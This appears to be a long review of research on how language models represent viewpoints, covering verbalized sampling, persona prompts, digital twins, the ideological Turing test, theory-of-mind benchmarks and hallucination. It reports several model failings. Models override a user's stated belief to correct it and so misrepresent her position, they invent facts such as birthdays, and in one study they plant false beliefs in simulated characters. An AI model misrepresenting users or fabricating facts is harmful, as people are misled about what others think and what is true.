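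Some of this has held up well. A chat model that gives the same two-sided answer five times serves its reader better than a base model that argues for yes three times and no twice, even though the chat model would score as less diverse on a measure of similarity between answers. Later experiments also fit the idea that post-training changes a model's output more than what it has learned. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o couldn't sample from a 50/30/20 split but could describe distributions of that kind almost perfectly.

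The claim that little of value disappears is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues found typicality bias among equally correct answers, so the bias works against good unusual answers as well as bad ones. Marie Curie is a good answer to a request for a famous physicist, but an answer limited to one name can't include both her and Einstein. Longer answers can include more viewpoints but still omit some, as OvertonBench's low coverage scores suggest.

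Lake and colleagues' test was also weak at detecting the loss of rare views. A position that appears in 5% of a base model's answers has only a 23% chance of appearing in a sample of five, so the comparison would usually miss its loss. Covering "both sides" is also a low standard for a question like the car ban, which has six.

### Asking for a distribution

If a sharpened model returns the most typical answer to any request, one remedy is to request several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The most typical response to that request is a spread of jokes, which should resemble the spread that the model learned in pre-training. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 10%, which pushes the model towards rarer ones.

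Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. In Tulu 3 after preference training, it kept about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for direct prompting. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 with direct requests and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. But a plain request for five jokes, without probabilities, scored 2.93. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90 with direct requests, 2.07 with a plain request for several poems and 2.39 with verbalized sampling.

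Asking a model to state probabilities may not help it cover more of the valid answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling, which asks for these probabilities, with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid ones and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers at once, which any user can do.

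Vague requests for diversity vary a model's opinions much less than specific personas do. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 value-laden questions to seven models and measured how much the opinions in their answers differed. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives, or raising the temperature, made almost no difference. A one-line persona prompt such as "You are an elementary school teacher", with a different occupation for each answer, added about 2.5 times as much variety as the best of the simpler methods. Adding age, race and location to the occupation often brought no further gain and on some models reduced variety. Yao measured only the spread of opinions, so the results don't show whether real teachers or bus drivers hold the opinions that models give them.

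Whether the recovered variety matches human variety depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to a children's charity. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of simulated donations closer to that in the original human conversations, but the simulated text was still harder to read than the human text.

The nearest test for opinions, by Jang and colleagues, used 100 questions from Pew surveys of the American public. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, one at a time, the total variation distance from the real results was 0.46. When it stated the whole distribution in a single answer, much as in verbalized sampling, the distance fell to 0.22, which means about 22 of every 100 responses would still have to change to match the public's. The survey also supplied the possible answers. On an open question,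 the model also has to generate the options, and any viewpoint it omits gets no probability.

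## Do people who hold a view recognise the model's account of it?

An answer can mention a view and still misstate it. For example, a chatbot might wrongly say that shopkeepers oppose a car ban because driving is convenient. People who hold a view are best placed to judge whether an account of it is accurate.

In the ideological Turing test, a person states an opponent's view and passes if people who hold that view accept the statement as one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in 2011, adapting Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation.

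### How well people imitate their opponents

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned the idea into an experiment on British disputes over veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccination. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of each dispute. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writers were on.

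An imitation passed if someone who held the view agreed with the imitation at least as strongly as people on that side agreed, on average, with their own side's reasons. The researchers rounded that average to the nearest point on the scale.

| Writers | View they imitated | Holders' rating of real reasons | Holders' rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans | Vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
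| Vegans | Non-vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Remain voters | Leave | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Leave voters | Remain | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
| Supporters of vaccination | Against | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Opponents of vaccination | For | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |

The imitated reasons were rated almost as highly as the real ones, at most 0.75 of a point lower. The 54% pass rate is better than it sounds, because the threshold is the average rating of real reasons, and many of those would fall below it too.

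Some features of the test made it easier to pass, though. Non-vegans were lukewarm about their own side's reasons, so a vegan could pass with a reason that non-vegans neither accepted nor rejected. When Brand and colleagues required clear agreement, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%. The researchers also rewrote reasons in the first person and removed insults. One writer had called opponents of vaccination "idiots" for fearing that they would become magnetic. The insult would have revealed the writer's own view in a live conversation, but the raters saw only a first-person statement of the fear.

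People who reported reading more about the topic, or discussing it more often with opponents, were no more likely to pass. Perhaps people can pass by giving only the most common reasons, which most of them pick up without trying. If so, language models should do well, since post-training pushes them towards common answers. A model could pass as a shopkeeper by saying "I'd lose customers" every time, without ever mentioning a less common reason, such as that some customers need a van.

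### Models in similar tests

No study appears to have tested language models this way, although it would be easy to mix a model's reasons in with the human ones. A LessWrong post, *ChatGPT and Ideological Turing Test*, conjectures that ChatGPT should pass because it can write a convincing-looking argument for any side. But an argument can convince outsiders even if people who hold the view would not give it. Participants in OvertonBench rated how well a model's whole answer represented their own opinions, not whether the passage about their side was accurate.

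Ordinary Turing tests show that models can sound like members of a group. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a leading model passed as human in Finland, partly because participants underestimated what a model could write and often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Style could also mislead judges in an ideological Turing test. For example, they might attribute an argument to a cyclist because it contains a few phrases that only cyclists use.

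Judges who know the person are probably harder to fool. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models imitating a volunteer's private messages fooled strangers much more often than acquaintances. In their own study, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues gave a model ten years of one author's messages and asked the author's friends and colleagues to identify the real author in a chat. The judges chose the model over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the model in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The conversations were about problems such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper, so the study provides little evidence about opinions.

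### Answering as a member of a group

Most evidence on fidelity comes from persona prompts. Argyle, Busby and colleagues reported encouraging results in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and found that its answers often followed the same patterns as those of the matching groups. Researchers began to call these simulated respondents "silicon samples", and companies started selling them.

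*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests whether the free-text answers of models given an identity are closer to those of people who have that identity or to those of outsiders imitating them. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity and question, they collected 100 answers from people with that identity, 100 from outsiders imitating them, and 100 from each of four models given the prompt "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America." They compared the answers using six measures of wording, meaning and position.

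One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. Testing four models on six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. Two political questions gave another 48 comparisons per identity. The models were closer to the outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

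The researchers trace the problem to the training text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so a phrase like "person with impaired vision" often comes from someone else writing about such people. When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is how a sighted person might imagine blindness shapes someone's politics.

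The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five possible positions. When writing about being non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group used the same ones. A real participant explained that they used both "he" and "they".

Two remedies helped a little. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of Black men. Names did the same for Black women but helped much less for White people. Raising the temperature made answers more varied, but GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's did.

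This is good evidence that the models of 2023 relied on outsiders' accounts. It is weaker evidence that members of the groups would reject the results, because the researchers compared texts by computer and didn't ask members to judge the models' answers. Brand and colleagues found that outsiders' imitations often satisfy the people they imitate, at least on well-known disputes. Resembling an outsider probably matters most when the answer depends on experience that outsiders lack, such as what it is like to be blind.

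### Digital twins of real people

A group label leaves out most of what shapes a person's opinions, so giving the model more detail about the person might fix the problem. A digital twin is a model that answers as one particular person, using extensive information about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies that compared twins with the people they were meant to represent.

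The researchers used an existing set of twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. For each twin, GPT-4.1 received all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters. The researchers then invited the people back for new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. The studies involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes.

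For each outcome, the researchers calculated the correlation between the people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers reproduced the differences between people perfectly, apart from any consistent shift or stretch in the scale, and 0 would mean no relationship. They also calculated accuracy, which is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

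| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with those of the real people, and their accuracy was only 0.014 higher than that of a generic model with no information about anyone. Giving the model hundreds of each person's answers helped it tell people apart, but only slightly. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and varied the settings. The highest correlation they reached was 0.232, with the original GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero.

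They describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins were too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they represented.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer still to those of personas built from demographic facts alone.
- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
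- Ideological bias: compared with the real people, the twins had more trust in others, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew facts that their humans didn't and made fewer of the usual errors of judgement. They did reproduce some famous errors when the experiment was a published one, probably because the model had read about it.

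The averages may overstate how closely the twins match people on contested questions, since correlations were lower on political outcomes and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. Tidier reasoning can also hide a real objection. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report a vaccine scenario that tests whether people judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, depending on which of five models was used. Someone who consulted those twins about a vaccination campaign would greatly underestimate how many people it needed to persuade.

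### How twins can score both 85% and 0.20

Another project reported much better results. Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The twins reached 85% relative accuracy, according to Peng and colleagues' summary. This measure allows for the fact that people don't always give the same answer twice:

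$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the twin matches}}{\text{share that the person matches when asked again}}$$

If a woman repeats 80% of her answers on a second occasion and her digital twin matches 68% of them, the twin's relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. Dividing by 80% is fair because the twin shouldn't be expected to match her answers more consistently than she does herself. The correlation of 0.20 doesn't include this adjustment, so even a perfect twin would score below 1.

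But relative accuracy can also be high because almost everyone gives the same answer. If 80% of residents want cleaner air, a model that answers "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time, even though it has no information about any individual. Peng and colleagues' study used twins from a dataset whose twins had earlier reached 88% relative accuracy, so much the same system can score high on one measure and low on the other.

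Park and colleagues also reported a correlation much higher than 0.20, but they calculated it across each person's answers to different questions. Suppose residents rate three statements from 1 to 7: that clean air matters, that a fee for drivers is fair, and that the city should ban all cars. A cyclist answers 7, 5 and 3, and a shopkeeper answers 6, 4 and 1. A model gives each of them a twin that answers 7, 5 and 2. The correlation within each person is almost perfect, because everyone likes clean air more than a total ban. But the twins are useless for comparing the two people, because their identical answers don't show that the cyclist rates the ban higher than the shopkeeper does.

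Zhang and Ma found the same pattern with newer models. Correlations across a person's answers were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30. Richer information helped when it was relevant. On personality questions, earlier answers closely related to the traits worked almost as well as everything known about the person, and both worked much better than demographics. Better methods could therefore produce better twins. The interviews may also have captured something that the 500 questions missed, but Park and colleagues' data aren't public, so other researchers can't check how much the interviews had already covered the survey's topics.

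How far digital twins can reduce the number of people a researcher must survey depends on how well the twins' answers correlate with real answers across people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that surveys some people, adds twins of many others, and uses the real answers to correct the twins' errors. For a simple average, standard theory implies that a correlation of $r$ reduces the number of people needed by at most a fraction $r^2$, however many twins the researcher adds. With $r = 0.20$, a survey of 100 people would still need at least 96.

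Wang, Hunt and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and added a study of what American partisans believe about each other. Their digital twins, which are models given profiles of individual people, could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and more detailed profiles improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants needed.

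### When does a persona change the answer?

A persona prompt seems to work when the model has already learned how such a person would answer. Chen (2026) tested this in *Telling Is Not Seeing* with models that can process images. The tests mostly concern perception, but they separate recalling facts about a group from answering as one of its members, which opinion studies tend to mix together.

In one experiment, 14 models had to name objects in photographs. Some prompts included a clear photograph and told the model that it had poor eyesight, such as 20/165. Others included a blurred photograph and no persona. Blurring reduced every model's accuracy, but describing poor eyesight had no effect on any of them. At the most severe level, people could only guess, while models with the persona still named between 84% and 98% of the objects. Yet when Chen asked three leading models to estimate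 how well people with each level of eyesight would do, they predicted between 80% and 98% of the real loss of accuracy.

Personas did change answers in a test of colour vision, where the viewer arranges coloured caps in order of hue. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 both made the errors typical of green-blindness in all 20 trials when told they were green-blind. When told they were red-blind, Gemini made the expected errors in only 2 trials and Claude in 7, because they usually gave the green-blind order again. When told they were blue-blind, Gemini made the expected errors in 15 trials and Claude in 17.

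A test of subtitle preferences comes closer to measuring opinion. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English viewers. Every persona the model played preferred two lines, so its answers didn't show this difference between the groups. In a related task, viewers chose between ways of splitting a subtitle across two lines. Giving the model a persona with a viewer's age, language and hearing didn't bring its choices closer to that viewer's. Giving it ten of the viewer's own choices did help it predict the other twenty, and helped just as much without the persona.

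The results may differ for opinions, since a model can read about the reasons people give but can't experience blurred vision by reading about it. Chen also used short personas, and longer ones might do better. Still, the subtitle results fit Peng and colleagues' finding that twins stay close to the generic model. The prompt "You are a shopkeeper" will probably produce the familiar worry about losing customers, but it is much less likely to produce the problem of carrying timber home on a bus unless it includes something that real shopkeepers have said.

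### Which uses of personas does the evidence support?

Personas are most defensible as a source of ideas for people to check. A council officer could use them to draft questions for a public meeting or find objections that a plan has overlooked. An invented objection does little harm at that stage, because residents can dismiss it. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried to get varied answers to questions such as what harm an app might do, they didn't need demographic personas to get the widest range on any of the four models. Random personas, with details such as a cat named George, gave the widest range on three of them. Yao likewise found that an occupation alone adds a lot of variety. Leaving out demographic labels also avoids results like GPT-4's tendency to open with "Hey girl!" when speaking as a Black woman.

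Asking a model directly what a group thinks is a better start than asking it to answer as a member of that group. A user can ask, "What reasons do shopkeepers give for opposing car bans, and how common is each?" GPT-4o came much closer to American survey results when it stated the whole distribution than when it answered as 100 people in turn, and Chen's models likewise contained more information about people than their own answers showed. The estimates still need checking against real data. Two of the three leading models estimated that one optical illusion would mislead almost nobody, but it misleads people strongly.

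The evidence doesn't support using personas to predict what a particular person thinks, or to replace a group in a consultation. These uses are riskiest for groups that outsiders often write about and for people with unusual views, because the simulated answers will tend to leave out what the consultation was meant to discover.

Anyone who plans to publish a generated account of a view can test it much as Brand and colleagues tested people. For the car ban, the publisher would mix the model's reasons with reasons from shopkeepers, hide the sources and ask other shopkeepers how strongly they agree with each. Asking them afterwards what is missing would catch an account that is acceptable but too general.

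## Can models keep track of what another person believes?

Shopkeepers have written about why they oppose car bans, and a model can draw on that writing to describe their position. But an individual shopkeeper's reasons also depend on what she knows. Suppose she leaves a council meeting early, and the council then announces an exemption for delivery vans. To predict what she will tell her customers the next day, a model that has read the minutes must leave out the exemption, because she hasn't heard about it. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what another person believes, knows or wants.

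### The false-belief task

The standard test comes from research on young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Young children often say the box, and they typically begin to pass at around age four.

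A language model can infer the answer "basket" from what Sally saw and missed, or it can repeat a familiar answer, because versions of this story are common in training text and the answer is nearly always the first hiding place. Both methods give the same answer to the original story, but an altered story can tell them apart. If the basket and the box are made of glass, Sally will see the marble in the box as soon as she walks in, so a model that infers the answer will say "box", while one that relies on familiarity will still say "basket".

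The early dispute about language models was about this difference. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, recounts that Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new false-belief tasks that no model could have memorised, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to standard tasks. In one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the fact that the person could now see the popcorn. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) then found that both people and models such as GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones. They also found that adults sometimes failed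 altered stories, so failing one doesn't by itself set models apart from humans.

### How newer models handle altered stories

Many newer models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four answered the Sally-Anne test perfectly. On a harder version, which asks what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake.

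The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had been trained on his. The reasoning models handled most of them well. In one story, a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" contains toys, and the models generally recognised that a person looking at the box would know it held toys. Reasoning helped Claude, which earned 10 of 14 possible points with it switched on and 7 with it off.

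Almost every model failed when the story was altered in either of two ways. In one version, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu can see the flower when he walks back in, but every model answered that he would look on the chest. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task", so familiarity with that task seems to have led to its error. In the other version, the flower is moved from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 earned any credit.

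De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the room. A simpler explanation may be that the flower stories leave the reader to work out what Adu can see, whereas the shoe-box story states that you can see inside, and that the flower stories otherwise follow the Sally-Anne plot very closely. The expected answer is also debatable, because the story emphasizes that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and he might head for the chest before he looks around. With one story per alteration and no human comparison, the failures suggest that models may miss unstated details, but they don't show how often this happens.

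Deliberately difficult stories can lower scores much further. Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for combinations of comings, goings and messages that models got wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy on those stories fell to 9%. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) report this result in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They tried a different way of separating inference from familiarity, by examining the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model that newer Qwen models have replaced.

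They studied its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The team recorded a head's output while the model read one story, inserted it while the model read a nearly identical story, and measured how far the answer moved. They did this for all 1,920 heads, using three kinds of problem:

- Alice sees where an object is and looks away while it moves;
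- a photograph shows an object, which then moves;
- a Python program copies a list and then changes the original.

In the belief stories, the photograph stories and the code, something keeps an old version of the facts after they have changed. Largely the same attention heads responded to that mismatch in all three. Their pattern of effects on the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code. A signal taken from the photograph stories also shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than a signal taken from the belief stories did.

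Memorised plots can't be the whole explanation, because the code contains no characters or plot. This model seems to have a general method for noticing that a record is out of date, though Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that it also has a mechanism specific to beliefs. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. A general method would be enough to work out that the shopkeeper hasn't heard about the exemption, but not why she opposes the ban.

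### Stating a belief and acting on it

In the Sally-Anne test, the question itself directs attention to Sally's belief. Everyday predictions rarely come with that help. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories to test both situations. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that has mouldy chips inside and walks to the till. A model answers three questions:

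- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid. Was that reasonable?

The first question tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to state what someone believes or knows. The others test applied theory of mind, the ability to use that information to predict or judge behaviour. The strongest of the 21 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored above 95% on the first question. Those three scored at least 30% lower on the second. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored highest on the second question, at 84.1%. Newer models have replaced all four of these models.

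*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) investigates whether models lack the ability to make these predictions or have it but don't use it. The paper tests three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B. On SimpleToM, Llama scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. Its average of 51.5% obscures how much better it did on awareness than on the other two tasks.

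The question offers only two actions, so guessing would score 50%. Llama scored 28.9%, which means it usually predicted that Mary would report mould she couldn't have seen, even though it had correctly answered that she was unaware of it.

When the researchers reminded the model of its own answer about Mary's awareness before asking about her behaviour, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding brief training on an answered example raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model an answered example without any training raised accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on judgement to 14.0%, which means Llama criticised more people for ignoring problems they didn't know about.

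So part of the gap comes from the model not using information it has, but probably not all of it. Another benchmark, DynToM, tests whether models can track how two characters' beliefs, feelings and intentions change over five scenes. Even when Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct mental states for each scene, Qwen scored only 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%, where guessing would give about 14%. On a third benchmark, OpenToM, the gap between explicit and applied questions was at most 8.5 percentage points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

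The three models are much weaker than the ones most people use, and the researchers chose answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, which in the basic test gave the models no chance to reason first. Larger models have produced a more mixed picture:

- Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to create beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Olivia wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its success varied more between settings than theirs did. It did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and four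 versions of Claude, up to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.
- Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play repeated games against a computer opponent. In a game about whether an employee should work or shirk, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round normally and 27.8, also about the human level, when the prompt asked it to predict the opponent's move first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek improved too but stayed below people.
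- Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, placed several copies of a model in a simulated house, with different information and a limited number of messages. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.4 answered 44.2% of the questions about its partners' knowledge and completed only 3.3% of the tasks. The researchers had generated those tasks from examples that models including GPT-5.4 had mostly failed, so low completion is partly a result of the design. On the standard tasks, a Gemini Pro model reversed the pattern, completing 39.2% of the tasks and answering 27.5% of the questions.

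GPT-5 probably performed differently on SimpleToM and the belief-planting task because the instructions differed. Slater and colleagues told the models which beliefs to produce, so beliefs were explicit throughout the task, whereas the Pringles story never mentions them. The developers have since replaced every model in these three studies with newer ones.

### Choosing a word with a partner

A game from researchers at Google makes it harder for models to succeed by recognising a familiar plot. It uses Schelling points, choices that people converge on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious. For instance, two strangers who have to meet in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

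*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and win if they choose the same word. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other.

| What the players know | Best choice | How often models converged on it |
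|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always; most others less than half the time |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | scalpel | Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always; others mostly 20–30% |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | Mostly 10–30% with a hint to consider the other player's knowledge; almost never without it |

The second row is closest to the shopkeeper case. The surgeon doesn't know that her partner is a tailor, so only her own profession can guide her. The tailor has to realise this and give up "fabric" and "stitches", which make sense as choices only if the surgeon knows her partner's job. When models failed here, the better-informed player was usually at fault, because it chose as if its partner had the same information. When neither player knew the other's job, they usually failed because at least one picked a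 word from its own profession. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in this case without the hint.

The researchers tested 14 models in 1,260 games, or 90 games each. Twelve were open models with at most 31 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The other two were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gemini 4 has superseded, and a lightweight Gemini model. Gemini's lead may be inflated, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten scenarios and may have picked words whose associations it could easily predict. No people have played the game yet, so nobody knows how often a human tailor and surgeon would both choose "bicycle".

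### When a user's belief is false

In the tests above, the mistaken belief belongs to a character or another player. The results change when it belongs to the user. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, who led the research, describes a user who tells a chatbot he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer is 10%, but the model instead explains that the idea is a myth.

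*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that measures this with 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. Their later journal paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that all 24 models tested had trouble acknowledging a false belief that the user stated in the first person. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. R1 is a reasoning model, so writing out intermediate steps doesn't reliably prevent the mistake, and Zou reports inconsistencies in other reasoning models. Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and R1, and may show drops of a different size.

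Models did much better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. The 2024 results on the *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard, which included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, show average accuracy of 80.7% for third-person beliefs and 54.4% for first-person beliefs. A model that can report what James believes but not what "I" believe has the concept of a false belief. The more likely cause is post-training, which teaches models to correct users' mistakes, and models may do this even when the user hasn't asked whether the belief is true.

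The same habit could distort a summary. A resident might wrongly believe that the ban will keep ambulances out and ask a model to summarise her position. The model might correct the error and drop her objection, so the summary would misrepresent her view. She might get a better summary by describing the view as a neighbour's, although KaBLE tests short questions, not summaries.

### Seeing from another position

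Models also have trouble working out what another person sees. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models, all since replaced, on overhead pictures of a person standing in a room with symbols on the floor. A 6 from the viewer's side looks like a 9 to someone standing opposite. In the hardest test, the models had to name the symbol that the person would see on their left or right. When the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer, accuracy was between 75% and 80%. When the person faced nearly the opposite way, it fell to 2% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 28% for o4-mini and 31% for o3. The reasoning models often did best when the two viewpoints matched or were opposite and worst in between, which suggests that they swapped left and right instead of working out the view. The pattern resembles the one in the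 word game, where models did best when both players had the same information.

### Reporting a position and tracking a person

A model asked for the reasons shopkeepers give for opposing car bans can report them from what shopkeepers have written, without keeping anyone's knowledge separate from its own. To predict what one shopkeeper will do tomorrow, the model has to keep track of what she has heard and use that information at each step. It would have to remember that she left before the announcement, infer that she still expects to lose her deliveries, and predict that she will sign the petition.

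As in Llama's mistake about the Pringles, a model could correctly state that the shopkeeper hasn't heard about the exemption and then predict that she will drop her objection because of the exemption. The prediction would read as a sensible account of a moderate shopkeeper, and a reader who hadn't met her would have no reason to doubt it. Digital twins that knew facts the people they modeled didn't know may have made the same kind of mistake.

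None of these tests used a contested question, and opinions could be easier or harder for a model to track than beliefs about where a marble is. People explain their opinions at length, which gives a model more evidence. But two people with the same information can still disagree because they want different things, so a model that perfectly tracks what each person knows could still misjudge what they care about.

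Someone who wants a particular person's view can reduce the risk by using two prompts. The first gives the model what the person has said and asks it to list what she knows, what she hasn't heard and what she wants. The second asks for her position based only on that list. This approach is based on the reminder that raised Llama's accuracy and the request for a prediction that raised GPT-4.1's earnings. The shopkeeper herself could also correct the list before the model writes anything in her name.

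## Are the facts offered for each viewpoint true?

A model can correctly report that shopkeepers expect to lose customers under a car ban, then support the point with sales figures from a town that doesn't exist. This mistake comes from how models learn facts and how developers score their answers, not from misunderstanding shopkeepers.

### Why models make up facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it.

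Pre-training works well for anything that follows a pattern. A model rarely misspells a word, because spelling is consistent across millions of documents. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict another person's.

Kalai and colleagues made this precise by linking two tasks, writing true statements and sorting true statements from false ones. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training text and half random false ones, and let the model sort them by calling a statement true if its probability is above a fixed cut-off. When the same model writes, its error rate is at least about twice its error rate at sorting:

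$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

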